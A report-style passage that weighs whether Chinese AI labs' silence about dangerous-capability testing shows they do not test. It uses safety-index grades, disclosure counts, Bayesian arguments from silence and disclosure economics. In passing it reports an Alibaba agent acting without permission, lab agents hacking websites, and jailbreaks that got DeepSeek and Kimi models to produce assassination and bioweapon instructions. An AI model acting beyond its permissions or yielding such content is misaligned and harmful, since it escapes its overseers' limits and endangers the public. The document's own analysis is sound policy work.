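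Some of the grades also give companies credit for doing what Chinese law requires. The institute gave its panel a summary of the relevant rules, and it attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to the regulatory environment rather than to leadership by the companies. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that reviewers for the previous edition, from December 2025, praised China's binding requirements on content labelling and incident reporting, which they thought made Chinese firms more accountable than Western ones on some indicators.

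The institute also has to assume that companies tell it the truth. This favours a company that describes its precautions over one that takes the same precautions but doesn't mention them. It would also favour a company that exaggerated its precautions.

The evidence on dangerous capabilities is more useful than the grades. The institute found no published tests of DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 covering biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming or manipulation. All five American companies in the index had published at least some such results for their flagship models. The SemiAnalysis count has no American figure, and this comparison is the closest available substitute. It shows a clear difference between the two countries' best-known labs.

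Z.ai is a partial exception. Its technical report for GLM-5 says the model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Z.ai presents the score as a measure of capability, and the institute did not accept it as risk assessment. Anthropic reports results from the same benchmark when it assesses the cyber risk of its models. Outsiders can learn something about danger from either company's score, but only Anthropic explains what it thinks the score means for safety.

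Alibaba's record is also mixed. Reviewers noted its disclosures about misalignment and credited it with properly addressing an incident in which an agent acted without permission. A lab can thus disclose a real safety problem and still have no results listed in a table of tests.

### Promises to publish

Of the three labs, only Z.ai promised to publish a safety framework, when it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, there were 16 signatories, and their frameworks were due by February 2025. Z.ai had still not published one by 3 June 2026, almost 16 months later, so it had broken its promise. Mistral, which also signed, had broken its promise too.

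Before the December 2025 edition of the index, Z.ai also indicated that it was developing a plan for existential risk. Six months later, the panel still gave it an F for existential safety. Saying that a plan is in progress doesn't commit a company to publish it by any date, so this isn't a second broken promise. But the grade gives outsiders little reason to treat the missing framework as a short delay.

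In December 2024, the AI Industry Alliance of China published a set of safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including Baidu, Tencent and Z.ai. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed at Seoul, also signed. The companies promised to carry out red-team tests and to be more open about the abilities and limits of their models, but they did not promise to publish frameworks with thresholds.

It is difficult to say whether the companies kept the promise of openness, because it was so general that a company could cite almost any technical report as proof. SemiAnalysis found too few model-specific results to suggest that the commitments made safety reporting routine, but that is not a clear breach. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai still received some credit on safety frameworks for signing them.

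The lack of frameworks seems to extend beyond these three companies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* says flatly that none of the leading Chinese companies has published a safety policy. This is the most complete gap in what the labs publish, and it doesn't depend on how anyone counts models. It is also the easiest for a lab to fill, because a framework requires no test results and need not reveal how a model works.

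### What DeepSeek has published

DeepSeek has the worst grade of the three Chinese companies, but it has published more about safety than its grade might suggest. In a public document on how its models work and how it trains them, DeepSeek repeats its general assurances about testing and says that it develops internal systems for managing risk. It uses specialized data to bring its models closer to human values, and a mixture of automatic filters and human review to deal with problems in its training data. It also admits that its models can give false information and that it can't guarantee they won't.

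Arab 48 explains that none of this would count as a disclosure under the SemiAnalysis rules. A reader can't learn from the document what DeepSeek tests for, how hard it tries to make a model misbehave or what result would lead it to delay a release.

DeepSeek gave more detail in the material accompanying its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, including on whether it trained its models on the output of American ones. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied deliberately adding synthetic data from OpenAI during the last phase of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Stanford CRFM found the disclosure helpful on how DeepSeek had acquired data for V3, but still could not tell which data came from DeepSeek's own web crawling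 and which from existing public datasets.

DeepSeek has published a jailbreak rate up to three times higher than those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica, which found the figure in the company's technical papers. DeepSeek says that a "risk control system" solves the problem. The China Media Project's staff doubted this because their own jailbreaks worked on DeepSeek's website, where the system was presumably running. Even a perfect filter on DeepSeek's servers could not protect a copy of the model running on someone else's computer.

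DeepSeek would probably not have published a comparison in which it does worse than its competitors if it kept quiet about safety only to hide bad results. However, one unfavourable comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek is generally candid, and publishing in an academic journal may have led it to include details it would have omitted from an ordinary launch. The Nature paper also appeared months after R1, too late for readers to use it in deciding whether the model was safe to release.

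DeepSeek published safety results for R1 but did not report on safety in the same way for its later flagships, V3.2 and V4. A lack of staff or awareness is a weaker explanation for this than it would be if the company had never published a safety result. DeepSeek knows how to test a model's safety and report the result, and it has chosen not to do so regularly.

Organisations other than the developers publish some Chinese test results. The state-linked institute CAICT invites companies to register their models for assessment. According to ChinAI, it planned to run its 2026 tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results. A search of developers' own documents could miss results published this way, though CAICT has anonymised most of its past results.

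### Warnings and unanswered questions

Chinese lab leaders warn about catastrophic risk less often than their American counterparts, but they are not all silent. Z.ai's chief executive signed the superintelligence statement. The Future of Life Institute reports that he and the company's chief scientist, Tang Jie, have both acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks and to align superintelligent systems, meaning to make them act as people intend. But Z.ai's corporate communications rarely discuss the subject.

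Most of DeepSeek's public remarks come from people below its top leadership. The company's head of AI governance spoke about ethical guardrails at a conference in September 2025. Chen Deli, a researcher, told a state-backed technology conference that he was optimistic about AI itself but pessimistic about its overall effect on society. He thought AI would eventually free people from all work and that this would "shake society to its core". Chen talked mainly about jobs and social upheaval, so his speech is better evidence that DeepSeek lets its staff voice worries in public than that they worry about weapons or loss of control.

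DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. According to a Reuters report that the institute cites, Beijing told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval. If that is right, the company's silence toward journalists could be the government's choice as much as its own. Such an order would not explain the missing test results as easily, because DeepSeek already publishes long technical reports and could include a safety section in them.

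Of the three companies, Alibaba comes closest to being silent on extreme risk. The institute found that the company and its leaders rarely discuss it publicly. But Alibaba has disclosed ways its own models misbehave, which is arguably more useful to outsiders than public statements about extinction.

Unanswered survey questions are the weakest evidence. The institute's 2026 survey gave Alibaba and DeepSeek a chance to describe their safety teams and outside tests, and neither company answered it. But 16 of its 35 questions were about whistleblowing policies. A company might not respond because it has a poor policy, because it sees no benefit in answering an American nonprofit, or because nobody had time.

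Unanswered requests from journalists are even less informative, because American companies leave them unanswered too. In September 2026, during the debate over pacing, CNBC got no comment from Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba or Tencent. But when Reuters asked for responses to the December 2025 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not immediately reply, and neither did Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Asia Financial reports that xAI sent the words "Legacy media lies", apparently as an automatic reply. Google DeepMind was the only company in the report to give a substantive answer. The lack of a reply from Anthropic and OpenAI would not be taken to mean that they have no interest in catastrophic risk.

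The claim that Chinese labs are silent on safety is true of safety frameworks and very nearly true of dangerous-capability tests on frontier models. It is exaggerated when extended to all safety results, because the 3.6% figure includes so many variants and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have each published something relevant. The lack of warnings is real at Alibaba but overstated at Z.ai. American companies also leave questions unanswered too often for this to set the Chinese labs apart. Openly rejecting safety concerns is different from silence, and few examples of it come from the labs.

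## When silence counts as evidence

Chinese labs publish very few dangerous-capability tests, but that doesn't by itself show that they run very few. Historians have long disagreed about when it is safe to infer from a missing record that something didn't happen, because so much is missing from old documents. Philosophers have restated the historians' rules in terms of probability, and economists have their own theory of why companies keep quiet about their products.

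### What a good argument from silence needs

The best-known example comes from a Sherlock Holmes story, which Duncan (2012) discusses in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*. Someone takes a racehorse from its stable at night, and the dog does not bark. Holmes infers that the dog knew the visitor, because dogs normally bark at strangers and barking would have woken the boys asleep in the loft. Duncan also discusses a harder case, the apostle Paul, whose letters contain few details of Jesus's life. Paul was writing to churches about their beliefs and quarrels, so he may have known much more than he had occasion to mention.

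In 1966 John Lange asked what would make an argument from silence conclusive. Roughly, the document's author must have meant to list every event of the relevant kind, and must have been in a position to know about the event in question. Few documents come close to meeting both conditions. According to Duncan, Lange thought such arguments could be suggestive but never conclusive. Lange wanted a version based on probabilities, but he doubted that anyone could measure them and expected historians to keep relying on "their hunches".

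Timothy McGrew gave a probabilistic version in *The Argument from Silence* (2014), which Milstead explains and extends in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*. McGrew asks how likely a writer was to notice an event if it happened, how likely he was to record it if he noticed, and how likely the record was to survive and reach modern historians. Multiplying the three probabilities roughly gives the chance that historians would have a mention of the event today.

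That chance shrinks quickly as the three probabilities fall. Suppose a historian initially thinks the event is as likely to have happened as not. If each of the three probabilities is 90%, there is a 73% chance of a surviving mention, and finding none raises the probability that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each is 67%, the chance of a mention is only 30%, and finding none raises the probability to 59%.

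Two of McGrew's questions are fairly easy to answer for the Chinese labs. A lab that has run a serious test knows the result. American readers would probably learn of a published result for a famous model, since researchers have searched for such results, though some might appear only in Chinese or without the model's name, as most of CAICT's do. The difficult question is whether a lab that had tested its model would publish the result.

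Most people in the American debate also learn of the silence second-hand. Milstead discusses a Victorian dispute with the same structure. Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later church historian Eusebius does not say that he did. This argument depends on six probabilities, three for each man. If all six are 95%, the silence is about as informative as in McGrew's first example, but if they are all 60%, which may not sound low, it provides almost no evidence.

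Someone who reads a news story about the SemiAnalysis count similarly depends on the lab to publish, on the researchers to find the result and accept it under their rules, and on the journalist to report it properly. The steps after publication seem reliable for a full test report on a flagship model, but they are less reliable for anything the rules exclude, such as a result that CAICT publishes anonymously.

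Even a thorough search that finds nothing may be only weak evidence of absence. In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), the philosopher Elliott Sober considers missing fossils of species that might have linked two others. Few animals leave fossils, and people find only some of those. If researchers had a 10% chance of finding a fossil of a species that did exist, their failure to find one would be only 1.1 times as likely if the species had never existed. Failing to find traces of an ancient village is stronger evidence, because villagers leave a lot of broken pottery and pottery lasts. If a careful dig had an 80% chance of finding something at an inhabited site, finding nothing would be five times as likely at an uninhabited one.

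SemiAnalysis searched systematically, but it could find only what the labs had published. If most labs that test keep the results to themselves, a lack of published results is weak evidence that a lab doesn't test, however careful the search, just as a lack of fossils is weak evidence that a species never existed.

If finding a published test would make someone more confident that a lab tests its models, then finding none must make them less confident, because their confidence beforehand is a weighted average of what it would be in the two cases. People often answer arguments from silence by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Taken literally, this is wrong, but it is often nearly right because the drop in confidence can be very small. Stephens (2011) examines the saying in terms of probability in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*.

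### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For a silent lab it gives:

P(lab tests, given silence) = P(tests) × P(silence, if it tests) ÷ [P(tests) × P(silence, if it tests) + P(doesn't test) × P(silence, if it doesn't)]

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a lab seriously tests its models for dangerous capabilities. A lab that doesn't test has a 99% chance of staying silent. The remaining 1% allows for a lab that publishes something that looks like a test result but isn't.

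First, suppose that labs which test usually publish, so only 10% of them are silent. The top line is then 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and the bottom line is 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.723. Silence lowers the probability that a lab tests from 30% to about 4%. If these numbers are right, silence is strong evidence that a lab doesn't test.

If instead labs seldom publish their tests, and 80% of those that test are silent, the probability falls only to about 26%. The table shows these two cases and others, along with the likelihood ratio, which is the share of non-testing labs that are silent divided by the share of testing labs that are silent.

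| Share of testing labs that are silent (invented) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a silent lab tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 4% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 11% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 18% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 26% |
| 95% | 1.04 | 29% |

The other figure in the ratio, the share of non-testing labs that are silent, matters much less. If it were only 90%, the result would be 5% instead of 4% in the first case and 28% instead of 26% in the second. So people who disagree about the strength of the evidence are almost certainly disagreeing about how often careful labs in China publish.

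They may also disagree about the starting figure. Someone who first gave a lab a 60% chance of testing would end up at 13% in the first case, not far from the person who started at 30%. In the second case they would end up at 55%, still far from the other person. When silence is weak evidence, it barely changes people's estimates, so a confident conclusion about a silent lab must come mostly from their other beliefs about the lab or about China.

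### Nine silent labs

One could reply that nine labs' silence is strong evidence even if one lab's silence is weak. Historians reason this way about ancient authors. *The Argument from Silence, Part 2*, a Secular Frontier blog post on whether early Christian writers knew of Jesus's empty tomb, discusses the idea that several silences strengthen the case that they didn't, because it would be a strange coincidence if every writer left it out by chance. The post treats each writer's silence as a separate piece of evidence.

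Suppose the claim is that Chinese labs in general test seriously, again with a starting probability of 30%, and that 80% of testing labs are silent. If the labs decided independently, the chance that all nine would be silent despite testing is 0.8 to the ninth power, or about 13%. If they didn't test, the chance would be about 91%. The probability of the claim would then fall to about 6%, even though each lab's silence alone was weak evidence.

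But the calculation is wrong if the labs are silent for the same reason. Suppose there is a 75% chance that some national custom keeps every testing lab quiet. Without such a custom, each testing lab has a 20% chance of being silent for its own reasons. Any single testing lab is still silent 80% of the time, as before. But if all nine labs test, they are now all silent about 75% of the time. Given that all nine are silent, the probability that Chinese labs test is about 26%, so the silence of the other eight adds almost no evidence beyond the silence of the first.

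Each new silence should be judged by how surprising it is given the ones already observed. Once it is clear that DeepSeek and Alibaba publish no dangerous-capability tests, it is less surprising that Moonshot doesn't either, whether or not it runs them. The labs work under the same national rules and watch one another closely, so they might share a custom of silence even if nobody told them to keep quiet.

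Counting releases makes this mistake worse. Many of the 813 releases without a safety disclosure came from the same few companies, where the same people probably decided what to publish about dozens of models. Repeated silence from one company is therefore mainly evidence about that company's disclosure policy. If someone treated the releases as independent observations, even a likelihood ratio of 1.2 per release would make them nearly certain that the labs didn't test.

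Silence with a shared cause can still be meaningful, because the cause might be carelessness. But more examples of the same silence can't do much to distinguish carelessness from custom. A lab that discussed safety openly would be more useful evidence, particularly if it became possible to check whether it also tested more than the others.

### Why economists expect good firms to speak

An argument from economics supports people who distrust silent labs. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. They showed that when a company can prove the quality of its product at no cost, and its customers know this, almost every company will provide that proof. Customers can then conclude that a silent company has the worst product.

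In a simple example, three equally common kinds of lab have models that deserve safety ratings of 10, 4 and 1. Each lab wants the highest rating it can get. It can prove its true rating for free or say nothing, but it can't fake a better one.

If all the labs were silent, customers would have to rate each one at the average, 5. The best lab would therefore publish to get its 10. Customers would then know that a silent lab was one of the other two kinds and would rate it 2.5, so the middle lab would publish to get its 4. Only the worst lab would still be silent, and customers would rate it 1, so it would gain nothing by hiding.

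Economists call this process unravelling. Each company publishes out of self-interest, to avoid being mistaken for a worse one, so the process doesn't depend on companies being honest or public-spirited. If Chinese AI worked this way, a silent lab would have either a bad test result or no result worth showing.

Part of the disclosure model fits Chinese labs better than American ones. Outsiders can test an open-weight model themselves, so its developer would find it harder to fake a good result and can't count on silence to hide a bad one.

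But unravelling begins only if somebody whose opinion matters to the lab rewards good results. A lab whose customers care only about price and programming ability has little to gain from proving that its model won't help with a biological weapon. Customers also don't penalize silence if they never expected a report. In the United States, readers of system cards have come to expect one with each major launch, but this matters only if the lab in question faces the same expectation.

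### When good firms keep quiet

Publishing also has costs, which Robert Verrecchia added to the theory in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose in the example that publishing is as bad for a lab as losing four points of its rating. The best lab still publishes, because its 10 leaves it with the equivalent of 6. The middle lab would get a 4 and be left with nothing, so it stays silent alongside the worst lab. Customers then rate both at 2.5, which is too low for the middle lab and too high for the worst.

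If the loss from publishing rises to eight points, even the best lab stays silent, because publishing would leave it with only 2, while customers who can't tell the labs apart rate them all at 5. Customers then learn nothing about quality from silence. The loss need not be financial, since detailed test results might help competitors or someone who wants to misuse the model.

Verrecchia's point applies to good labs that have results. Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), considered companies that may have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it. Suppose there are 90 labs, with 30 of each kind, but only 10 of each kind have test results. Assume again that publishing is free. The ten best labs with results publish them. If the other 80 labs stay silent, their average true rating is about 4.4, higher than the 4 that a middle lab could get by publishing. The middle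 and worst labs with results therefore stay silent too, because readers cannot distinguish them from labs that have nothing to publish.

Dye's theory is a weaker excuse for AI labs than for ordinary companies. A manufacturer may lack information about its product through no fault of its own, but an AI lab usually lacks dangerous-capability results because it decided not to test. Dye's argument shows why a silent lab's model may be reasonably safe, but not that the lab is careful, unless a regulator or an outside institute does the testing instead.

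These models therefore support a weaker conclusion than simple unravelling does. A silent lab probably lacks either excellent results or a strong reason to show them off. It may still test adequately and see little benefit in publishing, and such a lab is hard to distinguish from one that doesn't test.

### How people interpret silence

In practice, people often give silent companies too much credit. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in a laboratory game. A sender learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed it. Senders could not lie about the number. They earned more when the receiver guessed higher, while receivers earned more when they guessed accurately.

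If everyone reasoned as the theory predicts, senders with a 5 would show it, then those with a 4, and so on down to 2. Receivers would guess 1 whenever the number was hidden. Senders showed favourable numbers and hid unfavourable ones, but many receivers were not suspicious enough about hidden numbers unless they played repeatedly and got feedback. Senders' beliefs about receivers' guesses were accurate on average, and senders who expected to get away with hiding a number were more likely to hide it.

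This is good evidence that people can be too trusting of silence, even in a game designed to make it suspicious. It doesn't follow that Americans should be harsher on Chinese labs. In the game, every sender had a number and could show it for free, and the receiver knew this. Nobody can assume the same about a lab in Hangzhou, so a lenient guess about its silence might be reasonable, even though it was an error in the game.

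Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, studied a different situation, in which someone asks a direct question and gets no answer. They suggest that silence is revealing when a person would like others to believe something but doesn't want to lie. A politician who would like to say that a tax reform worked, but says nothing when asked, probably doesn't believe that it did.

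To test this, they gave 325 people in Britain eight short dialogues about a politician in an imaginary country who ignored a question about tax reforms. In some, the politician was the finance minister, and in others a junior member of parliament from outside the finance department. The politician was questioned either by a journalist in the street or in parliament, where lying was illegal. Participants took silence as a sign of bad news, whether the question was about good news or bad. They drew stronger conclusions when the politician was likely to know the answer and when lying carried a penalty.

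Young and colleagues had built a mathematical model of this reasoning, and its predictions explained 98% of the variation in the average answers across the eight dialogues. A figure that high is easier to reach with only eight averages, but the predictions were also close to the actual answers. The experiment shows how people interpret silence, but it can't show whether they would have been right about a real politician.

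A penalty for lying does little to stop an AI lab from vaguely assuring people that it tests its models, because nobody can check. Inventing a specific test result is riskier, especially for an open-weight model, which outsiders can test themselves. Other things being equal, a careless lab that wants a good reputation will therefore offer assurances and leave out results, as DeepSeek does. But a careful lab that finds results burdensome to publish would do the same.

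The reasoning also assumes that the silent party wants the questioner's good opinion and is free to answer. Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, criticizes a similar assumption about people who don't object to false or unwarranted statements. The usual theory treats conversation as a cooperative exchange in which anyone who disagrees can say so, and she argues that this leaves out the circumstances of systematically marginalized people. Large Chinese companies are hardly marginalized in her sense, but her objection applies to anyone who faces serious consequences for speaking. DeepSeek might be an example if Beijing really did tell it not to talk to the media without approval.

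### From practice to intentions

Even if the silence showed that a lab runs no serious tests, it wouldn't by itself show that the lab doesn't care about catastrophic risk. The lab might be worried but lack the staff or computing power for good tests. Running good tests wouldn't prove concern either, since a regulator or a large customer might have insisted on them.

Silence can nearly settle whether a lab tests and still leave much doubt about whether it takes catastrophic risk seriously. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of labs that test take the risk seriously, and so do 40% of labs that don't. With the earlier 30% chance that a lab tests, there is a 52% chance that it takes the risk seriously. If silence cuts the chance of testing to 4%, the chance that the lab takes the risk seriously falls to 42%. If silence cuts the chance of testing only to 26%, it falls to 50%. These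 figures assume that silence is evidence about a lab's attitude only because it is evidence about testing.

Intentions are harder still to infer from silence because they concern what someone would do in circumstances that haven't arisen. A lab that doesn't publish tests while its rivals are racing might gladly slow down if all of them had to, and a lab with excellent tests might refuse. The race argument also needs a conclusion about the Chinese government, but the labs write the technical reports.

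In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the international relations scholar Robert Jervis argued that leaders tend to see another state's behaviour as more centralized and deliberate than it is, and to explain its unwelcome actions by what it wants while overlooking the pressures it faces. An American who treats the publishing habits of nine competing companies as China's position on AI safety could be making both mistakes. But Jervis also knew that governments can be too trusting, as Britain was when it tried to appease Hitler, so his work is no reason to assume that China's intentions are good.

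In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo examined how British officials judged Nazi Germany before the Second World War and how American officials under Presidents Carter and Reagan judged the Soviet Union. She found that political leaders relied heavily on their earlier beliefs and on vivid impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies concentrated on military capabilities. If American officials judge China the same way, better disclosure by Chinese labs may change fewer minds in Washington than safety researchers hope, because a president would also weigh his existing beliefs and his impression of Xi Jinping from their last summit.

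Some kinds of silence are better evidence of intentions than others. A safety framework is a promise, so refusing to publish one may be a sign that a lab doesn't want to be bound. Z.ai's missing framework is the clearest case, since a lab that firmly meant to keep its Seoul promise would probably not have missed the deadline by more than a year. Its silence is fairly strong evidence that the promise was not a priority. It is much weaker evidence about whether Z.ai tests its models in private, and very little evidence of what Beijing would do if Washington proposed that both countries slow down.

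## Whether a lab that took the risk seriously would say so

How much we can learn from the Chinese labs' silence depends mainly on how many careful labs in China would keep quiet. At least one seems to have done safety work without telling the public. A group of American and British AI experts and writers visited DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud and several other companies, and one of them described the visits in *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*. A developer who trained one company's agents said the main challenge was stopping them from hacking websites. The team had written its own internal safety framework, drawing partly on the work of METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. No leading Chinese company has published such a framework, so outsiders would have counted this lab among the silent ones.

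The account doesn't name the company, and its author warns that the hosts were trying to make a good impression. A framework for unruly agents also might not cover biological weapons. Still, the case makes it harder to argue that any Chinese lab with a framework would publish it.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

The labs may say little in public because they report to the government instead. Brian Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that a company launching a public chatbot must test it for 31 risks listed in a national standard. For one set of questions, the authorities must find at least 96% of the answers acceptable. The company also gives the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, access to the model before launch, and several rounds of comments and retraining may follow. A lab that has done all this may feel it has already answered for its model's safety.

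However, the regulator seems to ask mostly about other dangers. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. They paid little attention to biological or chemical weapons. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis likewise found that China's binding rules mainly cover applications and do not require risk assessments based on what a model can do.

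Private reporting can therefore explain why a lab with toxicity or refusal scores doesn't publish them. It is a poor explanation for missing dangerous-capability tests, because the government doesn't appear to require them. That explanation would be much more convincing if a lab or regulator released a filing with biological or cyber results.

Chinese companies may also want to avoid attention. *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes an industry in which each company seems to be doing as much as it can before the authorities intervene. Such a company has little reason to announce that its model might help someone build a weapon.

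But the subject is not taboo. In his speech at the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping referred to "loss of control" over AI, apparently for the first time, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. A lab that mentioned the risk after that would only have been repeating the country's leader. Yet among releases up to mid-September, SemiAnalysis still found no frontier text model with a full set of published dangerous-capability tests. Two months is a short time for a company to change its habits, so another year of silence would be stronger evidence.

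A lab that wants to avoid attention has more reason to skip speeches about safety than to withhold safety test results, which it could publish in a technical paper, as DeepSeek did for R1.

Another explanation is that few people at the labs talk about extinction. Tse hears much less discussion of when AGI will arrive in Chinese companies than in the West. Graylin found that Chinese labs think of AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Many of the Chinese experts who do worry about it work outside the labs. Concordia AI counted about 31 groups in China that have published several papers on AI safety. Singer and colleagues describe how the China AI Safety and Development Association also gives a platform to senior figures such as Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computing.

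This might explain why labs don't discuss extinction, but a developer can worry about cyberattacks without having any view on superintelligence. It also hardly excuses the labs, because a lab where nobody thinks about losing control of AI doesn't take that risk seriously, even if nobody there decided to ignore it. Such a lab might be easier to persuade than one that had considered the danger and dismissed it.

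Job postings could help show which labs have begun to take an interest in safety. Wu, Denain and Ho point out in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) that companies must reveal what skills they want in order to hire the right people. An advertisement for someone to test models for biological risks would be useful evidence because the lab would have written it to attract applicants rather than to impress foreign critics.

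Testing also takes staff and computing power. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reports that officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu described the sector as too stretched to rival the American giants. Several people told Graylin that American chip controls undermine safety, because a lab short of computing power is more likely to cut corners. They had an interest in saying so, since export controls were among their main grievances.

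Scarcity does not seem to be the main problem, because richer labs would then disclose more than poorer ones. Alibaba is far larger than Z.ai, yet the Future of Life Institute's panel gave them the same grade for sharing information. The visiting writers also found that labs with plenty of computing power were as inclined as the others to deal with safety later. Lack of money is becoming a weaker explanation too. NDTV Profit reports that Moonshot has raised funds at a valuation of about $50 billion and that DeepSeek is close to raising $12 billion, though US restrictions still limit which chips they can buy.

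A lab might also fear that an honest report would be used against it. If it said its model was good at cyberattacks, American officials could cite that when they restricted Chinese models or chips. Alibaba and Tencent are already lobbying to get off American lists of restricted or suspect companies, and removal from such lists was the request Graylin heard most often. The labs may have reason to fear Beijing too, since Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. Chinese labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and they could lose customers if there were evidence that their models are dangerous.

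Some Chinese founders distrust the motives behind American warnings. Renjie Guo, who runs a Chinese AI company, told CNBC that American companies began issuing them once Chinese firms had built superior AI, and he doubted that the timing was a coincidence. Dagens PS's *Kina tiger om AI-riskerna trots oron från USA:s techbjässar* relays his remarks. But Guo did not say that fear of restrictions keeps anyone from publishing test results, which remains a guess based on the labs' situation.

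A lab with this fear would hide alarming results and publish reassuring ones, but Chinese labs publish very few dangerous-capability results of either kind. Silence doesn't protect them much. Shakeel Hashim thought DeepSeek's missing tests strengthened the case for denying China chips, even without a bad result. Outsiders can also find problems themselves. Mint reports that Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons.

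The labs may also not care much about safety. Graylin concluded that they generally treat it as compliance and already find the rules burdensome. Some other Chinese businesspeople also seem unworried. Ray Von, whose start-up OpenPie has money from Tencent, called the public debate about AI risk exaggerated. Alex Lu, the founder of a consulting firm, dismissed Anthropic's statements as marketing. wallstreet-online's *China ignoriert die KI-Warnungen aus den USA* relays both remarks from CNBC. Neither man speaks for one of the nine frontier labs, so their views are weak evidence of what those labs think.

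A completely indifferent lab would have no internal framework and would not react when outsiders found a problem, so the unnamed team's framework and Moonshot's review are evidence against complete indifference. But agents that hack websites and models that describe assassinations are also bad for business, so a lab could work hard on these problems without worrying about a catastrophe.

### Why a serious lab would probably publish something

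The strongest reply to these explanations is that a lab that has run a test could easily report the score in a paragraph and leave out any details that would help an attacker. Chinese labs already publish long technical reports on how they build their models, often in English. Tse says that Chinese researchers consider international conferences more prestigious than Chinese journals. A lab that releases its model's weights would also protect little by hiding a test score.

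Foreign customers give labs another reason to publish. Graylin reports that text models earn little in China and that demand from abroad has become the labs' main source of growth. One person the visiting writers met told *The Beijing News* that such exchanges might help Chinese models win over companies like Apple and Walmart. Large companies care about their reputations, even if they may not care much about biological weapons. A lab with good safety results could therefore publish them to stand out from its competitors, which would start the unravelling.

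Z.ai also promised to publish a framework, and DeepSeek and Alibaba signed a Chinese pledge to be more open about what their models can and can't do. A cautious company might well refuse to make such promises, but caution doesn't explain why it would make them and then publish so little. Even a lab that dislikes publicity could leave the testing and the announcement to CAICT.

This reply is most convincing for test results. It is less convincing for a framework, which restricts what a company can do. A lab might follow one sincerely and still not want customers, rivals and regulators to quote it back to the lab. The absence of public warnings is even weaker evidence, because a company can worry about a risk without believing that its chief executive should give speeches about it.

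In the earlier example with invented numbers, silence lowered the chance that a lab tests from 30% to 26% if four in five testing labs keep quiet, and to 18% if half do. Since publishing is easy, half seems the better guess for dangerous-capability results. The likelihood ratio is then about 2, meaning that a lab that doesn't test is about twice as likely to be silent as one that does. That is enough to matter but not to reverse a strong opinion. Someone who was 80% sure that a lab tested its models would still be about 67% sure after learning that it had published nothing.

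### Labs that talk about safety

The record of American and European companies suggests that talking about safety often isn't a good sign, though it should be if silence is a bad one. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI and Mistral as well as DeepSeek. xAI's framework sets risk thresholds, but no procedure connects a breach to a decision about releasing the model. The institute found no evidence that the company has a meaningful safety team.

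xAI had recently become more open, too. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that xAI and Z.ai had both shared more about how they assess risks. Seven months later, xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh and Z.ai had an F for risk assessment. Mistral's leaders often play down extreme risks and sometimes dismiss them.

The companies at the top of the index publish much more, but their reports can be hard to interpret. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for rarely explaining why their test results show that a model is safe. Models often score well on tests of biological and cyber abilities, which would normally be a reason for concern. The post also argues that the companies don't try hard enough to bring out their models' full abilities, and so underestimate those abilities.

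OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company. The published results therefore came too late to protect anyone from what the model might do during that time. But outsiders could make these criticisms only because the companies had published something. A detailed report is good evidence that a company tests its models, but much weaker evidence that it tests them well or acts on the results.

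Even some people who want Chinese labs to copy American ones have reservations about American practices. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* calls these practices commendable but insufficient.

### Promises that American labs broke and kept

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The old version committed the company to pause development, on its own if necessary, when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

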